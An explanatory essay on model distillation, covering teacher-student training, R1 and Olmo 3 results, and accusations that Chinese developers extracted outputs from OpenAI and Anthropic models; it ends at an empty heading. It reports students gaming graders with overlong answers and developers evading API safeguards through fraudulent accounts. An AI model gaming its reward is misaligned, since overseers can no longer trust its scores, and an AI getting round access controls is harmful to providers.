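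Tools produce much of the text in such a record, including search results and error messages. *AgentTune* (2026) keeps this text in the record but leaves it out of the loss, which is summed only over tokens that the teacher wrote. The student then learns what to do next without learning to reproduce search results. On a test of contract review, a very small student trained this way scored 45.8, against 41.0 when the loss also included the tool text.

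Chinese models can also serve as teachers. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) collected records from Claude Opus 4.6 and three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5). To compare the teachers fairly, the study trained two Qwen3 models on tasks that all four had solved.

A teacher can also rewrite text that the developer already has, for instance by turning a messy web page into a clear explanation. Most of the content then comes from the original text, and the teacher mainly changes its wording and structure. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Wang and Renda, 2026) calls such rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining data. For a model of 300 million parameters, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) estimated that simple rephrasing made each real document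 worth 1.48 documents, and that adding explanations to the documents raised the figure to 1.80.

Rewriting probably depends less on access to American models than the other uses do, because the model doing the rewriting doesn't need to be very capable. Wang and Renda had models rewrite their own pretraining text and trained new models of the same size on the result. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new models did better than the best ones trained on the original text alone.

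It can be hard to decide whether data processing of this kind counts as distillation. Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, describes a developer who uses a GPT model to create training data for a small model that converts PDFs to text. The small model converts a huge number of documents, and the developer trains a third model on them. The third model's training data contains no answers from GPT, though the small model that produced the data was trained on them.

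The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. It scores them against a list of criteria, and the scores serve as rewards. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of grading. The student learns the teacher's standards for good work rather than copying its wording. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) emphasises that the student also gets feedback on its own mistakes, whereas fine-tuning shows it only the teacher's text.

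Because the student keeps producing new attempts, grading through an API needs new queries throughout training and stops when access stops. Chi and colleagues instead trained a separate grader on the answers they had already collected. For each prompt, the grader gives a score D to the teacher's stored answer and another to the student's new one, with the loss

L_grader = −log σ(D(teacher) − D(student))

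Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores much higher than the student's. The student's reward is the grader's score for its answer, so it improves by writing answers that the grader cannot distinguish from the teacher's. When the researchers froze the grader, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores with overlong answers. Training the grader and the student together prevented this.

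### The Shanghai Jiao Tong study

In November 2024 a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024), an unusually frank account of distilling o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The team argued that attempts to replicate o1 often relied on undisclosed distillation, and set out to show how far this simple method could go.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B, already a specialist mathematics model, was fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples distilled from OpenAI's o1. It then solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for the smaller o1-mini. That is impressive for so simple a method, but a one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck, and o1-mini was far ahead. The score also reflects Alibaba's earlier training as well as o1's answers.

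The team also wanted to know how this training would affect other abilities. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and translated them with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, as AsiaOne reported. With the originals, this made 10,750 examples in Chinese and English, roughly a hundredth of the million prompts that Lambert considers typical for fine-tuning. The team then trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on them. Although the examples were all mathematical, the model became better at open-ended questions and less likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

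Huang and colleagues questioned their own success in the paper's subtitle, "Big Progress or Bitter Lesson?" They warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by more advanced companies. They also worried that researchers might learn to copy a reasoning model without learning how to create one. Their experiment with two models could not test these concerns, which are about habits and incentives.

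### Why bought answers can replace chips

As the former Alibaba engineer pointed out, a developer can pay for an answer once and reuse it. Chi and colleagues went through their collection of answers three times in a single training run, and Huang and colleagues doubled theirs by translating it. The same answers can also help train models of several sizes and, later, their successors. The buyer pays only for the additional training, and the teacher's owner bears no further cost.

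Buying answers also saves a developer the computation needed to find them. Suppose its own model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. The developer then has to generate a million tokens on its own chips, on average, to get one correct solution. A stronger teacher model that succeeds half the time needs about 40,000 tokens, generated on someone else's chips.

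For this reason Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". It suits companies that have money but cannot get enough chips, and they can pay as they go without committing to a large data centre. American teams with few chips face the same problem. For Olmo 3, Lambert's team used donated cloud credits and millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer to generate synthetic data, because it had no comparable computing power of its own.

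Generating the text, however, takes little computing power by a large developer's standards. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but if the teacher used 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 operations. About 150 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in a month, running at a fifth of their top speed. Even if this estimate is several times too low, a large developer could spare the chips.

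With those 150 chips, a Chinese developer could generate as much text from its own model, but the answers would be only about as good as that model, or somewhat better after filtering. Buying answers lets it use abilities that took an American company far more compute to create, through pretraining, reinforcement learning and failed experiments. Bought answers are therefore most valuable when the teacher can do something that the buyer's own models still do badly or at great cost.

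## What training on a stronger model's outputs adds, and what it cannot supply

In an influential 2023 experiment, models trained on a closed chatbot's outputs picked up its style but little of its ability. Less than two years later, DeepSeek fine-tuned small models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and their mathematics scores rose greatly. The two results are compatible, and the differences between the experiments help explain what a model can learn from a stronger model's outputs.

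### Style without substance

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested the then-popular belief that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

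Benchmarks gave a much worse picture. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad conversations made both models worse at recalling facts but very good at imitating ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the best-trained imitator did so 81% of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question agreed on using a list 83% of the time.

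Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. They also warned that training a student on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. But they found that narrow imitation worked, as the last row of the table shows, and they expected that a company with a base model as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's behaviour. The leading Chinese developers of 2026 are much closer to having such a base model than the users of LLaMA were in 2023.

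### DeepSeek's students

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used R1 to build about 800,000 training examples, three quarters of them mathematics and code. For the reasoning problems, the team sampled several answers to each and kept only correct ones, with their full reasoning traces. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek then fine-tuned several open-weight models with two or three passes through this text, and did no reinforcement learning on them.

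The table shows the Qwen students' scores on the 2024 AIME contest, MATH-500 (500 easier competition problems) and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The American models at the bottom, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do not write long reasoning traces before answering.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
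| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |

The smallest student, which could run on a phone, beat both American models at mathematics, but it scored little above the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions.

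DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter student's base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled student scored higher on all three, and also on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 57.2% to 40.2%. Because both versions started from the same base model, this is good evidence that a small model learns more from a strong teacher's traces than from its own trial and error. However, the comparison excludes the work of training the teacher, R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had to build first.

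The improvement was also very uneven. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tested R1's 32-billion student alongside Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 32B:

| Test | R1's student | Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 56.3 | 13.4 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 61.8 | 44.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
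| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 23.8 | 36.7 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 26.2 | 81.9 |

R1's student was far better than Alibaba's version at the subjects that dominated its training examples, slightly worse at recalling obscure facts, and much worse at chat. Alibaba had tuned its version for conversation, so the chat result does not prove that R1's examples did any damage. Still, anyone who looked only at the AIME scores would badly overestimate what the student had learned.

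Several things had changed since 2023. R1's outputs included its reasoning steps, while ChatGPT's had mostly been finished answers. DeepSeek used almost 30 times as much text as the Berkeley team, checked its reasoning examples for correctness, and started from much better base models. The experiments can't show how much each of these differences mattered. The older finding has held up best for factual recall, probably because a student model can learn a method from many examples but can learn an obscure fact only if it appears in the training text.

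### How much compute a teacher can save

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, made a more systematic study at Apple. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and worked out when distillation beats ordinary training at equal cost. They used the original method, in which the student sees all the teacher's probabilities, and applied it to pretraining. The results therefore don't carry over directly to text bought through an API, but the accounting is useful:

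C ≈ 3 F_S D_S + F_T (a D_S + 3 b D_T)

C is the total compute. F_S and F_T are the compute needed to run the student and the teacher on one token, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running on it. The variable a is 1 if the developer must supply the compute to run the teacher, and b is 1 if it must supply the compute to train the teacher. Otherwise, each is 0.

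If a developer had to train a teacher for a single student (b = 1), ordinary training always produced a better student for the same compute. If the teacher already existed, distillation produced a better student up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always caught up. A Chinese company that queries an American model and counts only its own compute has both switches at 0, the case most favourable to distillation in the study.

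The scaling law itself has roughly this form:

L_S = L_T + h × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on real text (lower is better), N is the student's size, and D is the amount of text it trains on. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises h, which measures how hard it is for the student to imitate the teacher. Beyond some point, the rise in h outweighs the fall in L_T, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The best American model therefore isn't automatically the best teacher for a small Chinese one, although larger students can make use of better teachers. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that outputs from a particular teacher have often made a student unexpectedly worse, and he calls choosing and mixing these outputs a research problem.

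### Epoch AI's estimate

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI guessed that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold but probably not tenfold, so it probably can't fully make up for a leading Chinese developer having a tenth of a rival's compute. Epoch AI calls this a weak guess, and the evidence behind it is thin.

Some of the evidence comes from models trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compared them with models trained without such a teacher and found that they needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. A footnote in Epoch's essay says that these models had access to R1's probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on text. The evidence therefore applies more directly to API customers than the essay suggests.

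Results on MATH and GPQA probably differ so much because many MATH problems can be solved with standard methods and careful checking, which the traces demonstrate repeatedly, while GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. A few billion tokens of mostly mathematics and code add little of that knowledge. R1's MATH score is also near the maximum, so a much weaker model can come close to it. If a student must keep at least 95% of its teacher's score, the 7-billion-parameter model meets that threshold on MATH with about a fifth of the parameters that R1 uses for each token. No student in the table meets it on AIME or GPQA.

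The choice of base models somewhat exaggerates the MATH result, because DeepSeek built its two smallest Qwen students on versions that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. But a student based on Meta's general-purpose Llama 8B scored 89.1% on MATH-500, against 92.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, so the specialisation is unlikely to be the main reason for the result.

Epoch AI also relied on Olmo 3, whose 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The essay treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on the effect of using other models' outputs, because Olmo's developers also improved much else. The models' performance also differed. In the results that Ettinger and colleagues report, the later Olmo 3.1 version beat Qwen 3 on seven of 16 tests and trailed it by ten points on GPQA.

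Counting only training tokens also leaves out the computing needed to make the examples. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generating and filtering synthetic data for the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD's MI250X chips. Training the family's first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips 56 days, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The AMD chips are older and slower, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but generating the data clearly took a lot of computing.

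OpenAI's mini models seem, judging by their speed, to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI can train a mini model using the larger model's internals as well as its outputs. The mini models also do worse than the larger ones on tests that require a lot of recall.

These comparisons measure pretraining compute, training tokens and parameters, and there is no simple way to convert one into another. A several-fold saving is a reasonable guess for a student model that has to be good at many things, but the saving can be far larger for a single well-chosen skill.

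### Learning from checked attempts

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest example of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, because the company trained it without any example traces.

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model without fine-tuning. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt (later doubled). A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model could earn a separate reward for using the right format. As a researcher pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, such training suits mathematics and code better than chat, because answers in mathematics and code can be verified, while people's preferences in chat are subjective.

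The training procedure then compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its advantage. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct. If we ignore format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt because nobody grades the individual steps. A correct attempt may contain mistakes, but over many thousands of questions, useful habits appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

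The attempts have to come from the student because the calculation estimates how a small change in the student's probabilities would change its success rate, and this estimate is reliable only for text the student is likely to write. If a teacher's solution contains a step the student would almost never take, making that step more likely amounts to fine-tuning. The student also needs to see its own mistakes, which may differ from the teacher's. Attempts from a slightly older version of the student still work. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so the model had already changed slightly by the time it trained on most of them.

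Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, even though training on a token takes about three times as many operations as running over it. In training, the model can process a whole attempt at once, but when generating, it writes one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory for each, so the chips spend much of their time waiting. Chips that finish early may also sit idle until the longest attempts are done, and attempts at questions that are too easy or too hard go to waste.

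R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, and a developer cannot buy those attempts from Anthropic or OpenAI. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 27 billion tokens, more than six times the text DeepSeek used to train the models distilled from R1.

### What R1-Zero learned without examples

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The model was awkward to use because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. Renting Nvidia H800 chips for the run's 101,000 GPU-hours would have cost about $202,000. One researcher said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that the approach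 was soon "quite influential" among researchers.

R1-Zero wasn't entirely free of American influence. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the pretraining data for its base model, V3-Base, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add such text on purpose. V3-Base could have learned something useful from those answers.

DeepSeek also repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. OpenAI introduced o1 a month later, so the model's training data could not have included o1's outputs. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Alibaba's training data may still have contained ordinary chatbot answers, but a model can evidently develop the long, self-checking style of reasoning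 without training on another reasoning model's outputs.

How well reinforcement learning works depends heavily on the base model, however. In DeepSeek's early trials, it produced no meaningful gain on the AIME math benchmark in models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, whose answers became repetitive as they got longer. Small models therefore have the most to gain from training on a stronger model's traces. Reinforcement learning is a workable alternative for the leading Chinese developers, whose models are far larger.

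### Is distillation only a starting point?

Some people who train models think distillation supplies little more than a starting point. They argue that developers use the teacher's text before reinforcement learning begins, and that the largest advances come afterwards, from the student's own attempts. On this view, the hard parts are the tasks, the graders and the software that keeps thousands of chips busy, which access to Claude doesn't provide. A developer without a teacher could sample many answers from its own model, fine-tune it on the correct ones, and then begin reinforcement learning.

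Lambert thinks distillation can bring quick gains in areas where a developer has no training pipeline of its own, but he doubts that it is crucial to what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining. He points out that their published research shows excellent infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

Training first on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute that reinforcement learning needs. If a model solves a question with probability p, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is 15% at p = 1% and 81% at p = 10%. If some good examples can raise the success rate from 1% to 10%, many more questions produce a success to learn from, and far fewer early attempts are wasted. The advantage shrinks as training continues, since a model without the examples also improves. But if a model never succeeds on its own, it can learn the skill only with examples.

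DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1 show how much initial training on example reasoning traces can help. To make R1's output more readable than R1-Zero's, the company had people and models rewrite several thousand of R1-Zero's traces, then trained V3-Base on them before applying reinforcement learning.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| V3-Base | 15.6% |
| V3-Base fine-tuned on several thousand edited traces | 59.0% |
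| The same, after reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| V3-Base fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| The same, after more reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8% |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9% |

Training on a few thousand traces produced about two thirds of the improvement that had taken R1-Zero 10,400 steps, which is more than the phrase "starting point" suggests. But DeepSeek had made the traces itself, and they contained skills that R1-Zero had developed through reinforcement learning. Once it had the traces, DeepSeek needed another 41,000 GPU-hours to train R1, less than half of what R1-Zero had taken.

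A company with reasoning traces from a stronger model could have skipped R1-Zero and saved roughly $200,000 in chip time. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, so in early 2025 a developer with a model that large could easily afford to do without a foreign model's outputs. The saving is probably larger for the bigger reinforcement-learning runs of 2026. The $200,000 also excludes the cost of failed experiments that a company can avoid when it already has working examples.

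Olmo 3 shows what each training stage adds when the traces come from other developers' models. The team first fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter model on about 2.3 million examples, then tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. It continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days to make version 3.1.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After tuning on pairs | After reinforcement learning | Version 3.1 |
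|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

Fine-tuning on other models' traces was enough for a strong AIME score, and a single run took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The extra 21 days of reinforcement learning took about 113,000 GPU-hours and added 5.6 points. Reinforcement learning mattered much more for following precise instructions, but neither it nor tuning on pairs improved knowledge much. Ettinger and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helped more after tuning on pairs than directly after fine-tuning. This supports the reply, because the model with the better start gained more from later training.

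The American Olmo team got this start largely from Chinese models, taking most of its mathematics and code traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and its reasoning traces for chat and safety from DeepSeek's R1. Chinese developers can use the same open-weight teachers instead of an American model, although these teachers won't help with skills that only the newest American models have.

Starting from examples also doesn't always produce a better final model. R1-Zero outscored R1 on GPQA Diamond, by 75.8% to 71.5%, and on China's national high-school mathematics olympiad, by 88.1% to 78.8%. DeepSeek had suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model explores. These scores are consistent with that but don't prove it, because R1 was also rewarded during training for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

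### The teacher as grader

A teacher model's grades add little to reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, because a program can usually check the answer with very little computation. They are more useful for writing, advice and other work that has no single right answer.

DeepSeek managed this without an American grader. Its V3 model compared pairs of answers, and the company trained a grader on 66,000 of the results. In the final stage of R1's training, which used this grader, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6. DeepSeek used rewards from such graders only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because a model that trains against a grader for too long learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

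A stronger American model might be less likely to give bad answers high grades, which could be an advantage for open-ended work. But the student model still has to generate all the attempts, so most of the compute is still needed. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that the grading Anthropic reported at DeepSeek was part of a live training run, because the requests came from so many scattered accounts.

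A teacher model can also write tests in advance for checking another model's answers. The Olmo team used test cases from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide which of QwQ-32B's programs were correct. A developer could also use such tests in reinforcement learning, and would still have them if it lost access to the teacher.

The starting-point argument is probably weakest for agents. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 scored only 49.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 42.0% for V3. When an attempt takes an hour instead of a minute, each wasted attempt loses much more time, so good examples are more valuable. Lambert judged in February 2026 that Claude had become a more valuable teacher than its earlier versions because no other model quite matched its behaviour as an agent. He expected that advantage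 to fade within months.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A developer that uses distillation may be able to surpass the company it copies from, because it can do more than copy. It can keep only the teacher's best work, combine several teachers, and then train the student on the student's own attempts. Gudibande and colleagues thought that the teacher's abilities set a rough upper limit, which is a fair rule of thumb for plain fine-tuning on unfiltered answers.

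Busbridge and colleagues found that some students predicted text better than their teachers, even without such help. The second term in their formula is always positive, so the formula can't reproduce this result and is only an approximation in those cases.

Olmo 3.1 comes close to being a practical example. It scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, while R1, with about 20 times as many parameters, had scored 79.8%. That difference is too small to show that Olmo 3.1 is better, and its developers had used R1's traces for chat and safety, not mathematics. Olmo 3.1 caught up in mathematics, where its developers could generate checkable problems, but stayed far behind on the science questions in GPQA, scoring about 57% against R1's 71.5%.

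Lambert argues in Interconnects that Chinese models could pass American ones even if they rely on distillation. His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which he recalls being ahead of the larger Opus for a time, probably in version 3.5. He credits much of that lead to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. He still thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass American ones, and that much depends on when each model comes out.

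The comparison does refute the word "never", but a Chinese developer is in a much weaker position than Anthropic was. Anthropic had full access to the teacher model and could have used a version of Opus better than the one on sale, in which case Sonnet may have surpassed the public model but not its real teacher. An outside customer sees only the text that a released model produces, and that model's owner is usually already training the next one. To surpass that next model, the customer's model would need abilities that its teacher lacks. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own experiments that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

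## What Chinese developers are reported to have taken from American models

American companies can see who queries their models and roughly what for, but they can't see what happens to the answers. Chinese developers know what they trained on but have published little about it for their largest models. The US government may know more, but it has released its conclusions with very little evidence. The evidence that Chinese developers collected American outputs on a large scale is therefore much clearer than the evidence of what those outputs did for their models.

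### OpenAI and DeepSeek's R1

The first prominent accusation followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around the API's safeguards to extract o1's reasoning, which OpenAI hid from users.

OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to a House committee on February 12, 2026. According to *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI wrote that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

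OpenAI holds the account records, so it is well placed to make claims about access. But those records can't show which DeepSeek models were trained on the answers, or how much those models improved as a result. DeepSeek's experiments weaken the idea that R1 needed o1's reasoning, since a Qwen model older than o1 developed the same self-checking style through reinforcement learning alone. R1's other training data could still have included text from OpenAI's models.

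DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said that any OpenAI text in its pretraining data had come from ordinary web pages. It also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, *Scientific American* reported.

This denial and OpenAI's memo could both be true. DeepSeek's statement concerns R1, whereas OpenAI complained in 2026 about efforts to train R1's successor, according to Bloomberg's account of the memo in the Taipei Times (2026). The denial is also fairly narrow, because it covers only reasoning examples from one American company.

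Critics sometimes cite DeepSeek's own paper as evidence that it distilled American models. In written testimony for the same House committee, Mahmood called R1 the product of a distillation attack and pointed out that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve it. But external data doesn't have to come from American models. The first reasoning examples DeepSeek describes using were edited traces from its own R1-Zero.

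### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on February 23, 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

The three companies sought different things from Claude. MiniMax focused on programming agents and tool use. Moonshot was also interested in data analysis, images and models that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria and write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. It also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that Chinese censors would accept, which is unrelated to catching up with American AI.

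Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions. It used account data to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek and found matches with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot fully verify the identifications, but they are specific enough that a mistake about all three companies seems unlikely.

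To identify exchanges meant for training, Anthropic looked for very large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, aimed at a few valuable skills. That is a sensible test, but the published totals do not show how many exchanges were for training and how many were ordinary work. MiniMax's total could include a lot of ordinary work, since its engineers reportedly also used Claude Code as a tool.

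Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that version within 24 hours. This fits Anthropic's account, since a developer building a training set would want the strongest teacher model available, but programmers using Claude only as a tool might have switched just as fast.

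Anthropic also wrote that the rapid advances of these developers "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but offered no measurement to support this. In the same post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, a policy it has long supported. Anthropic's commercial and political interests are no reason to reject its counts, but the counts alone don't establish that the developers' advances depend on American models to this extent.

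The accusation against Alibaba involved far more traffic. In a letter dated June 10, 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the requests concentrated on software engineering and on reasoning by agents. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

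That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day for each account. One programmer using an agent could easily produce that many, so no single account would have stood out. Anthropic attributed the campaign to "operators affiliated with" Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, which is looser wording than it used in February. Alibaba is a large group, so this could mean the Qwen team, a contractor or a different business.

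### From exchanges to training text

Lambert roughly estimated how much text the February figures represent. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The table applies the same assumption to each developer, including Alibaba, which Anthropic accused after Lambert had published his estimate. It also includes a lower estimate based on 1,000 tokens per exchange, about the length of a substantial chat answer.

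| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, at 1,000 per exchange | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | 28.8 million | 29 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

The figures in the right column depend on what Anthropic counts as an exchange. If it means one request and one reply, an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish a programming task, and each new request usually repeats the files, commands and error messages that came before. Ten thousand tokens per exchange is then quite plausible as a count of all the text sent and received, but much of that text would be repetition, and Claude would have written only part of the rest. The amount of new text worth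 training on could be several times smaller than Lambert's estimate.

Even so, MiniMax probably collected enough text to meaningfully improve a model. Lambert considers a fine-tuning set of 200 billion tokens, ten times the size of Olmo 3's, very reasonable, and he concluded that the combined Moonshot and MiniMax collection could meaningfully improve a model's later training. On the lowest estimate, MiniMax alone would still have collected 13 billion tokens, about three times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's outputs.

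Cost would not have been much of an obstacle. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Fable 5, according to InfoQ (2026). At the Opus price, 400 billion tokens would cost $10 million if all of them were output. The developers probably paid far less, because input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens and the developers often used cheaper subscriptions and resellers.

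Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next large model. He guessed that they came from a small team working without most of the company's knowledge. He is very likely right about the effect on the model's general ability, since DeepSeek already had its own reasoning models and large collections of traces.

But a small, well-chosen dataset can have a large effect on a model that lacks a particular skill, as DeepSeek's few thousand edited traces showed. A set of 150,000 graded answers might also have helped DeepSeek build a better grader of its own. In addition, Anthropic counted only the use of Claude that it detected, and Lambert himself noted that it is hard to know what else these developers collected from Claude or other American models.

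### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5

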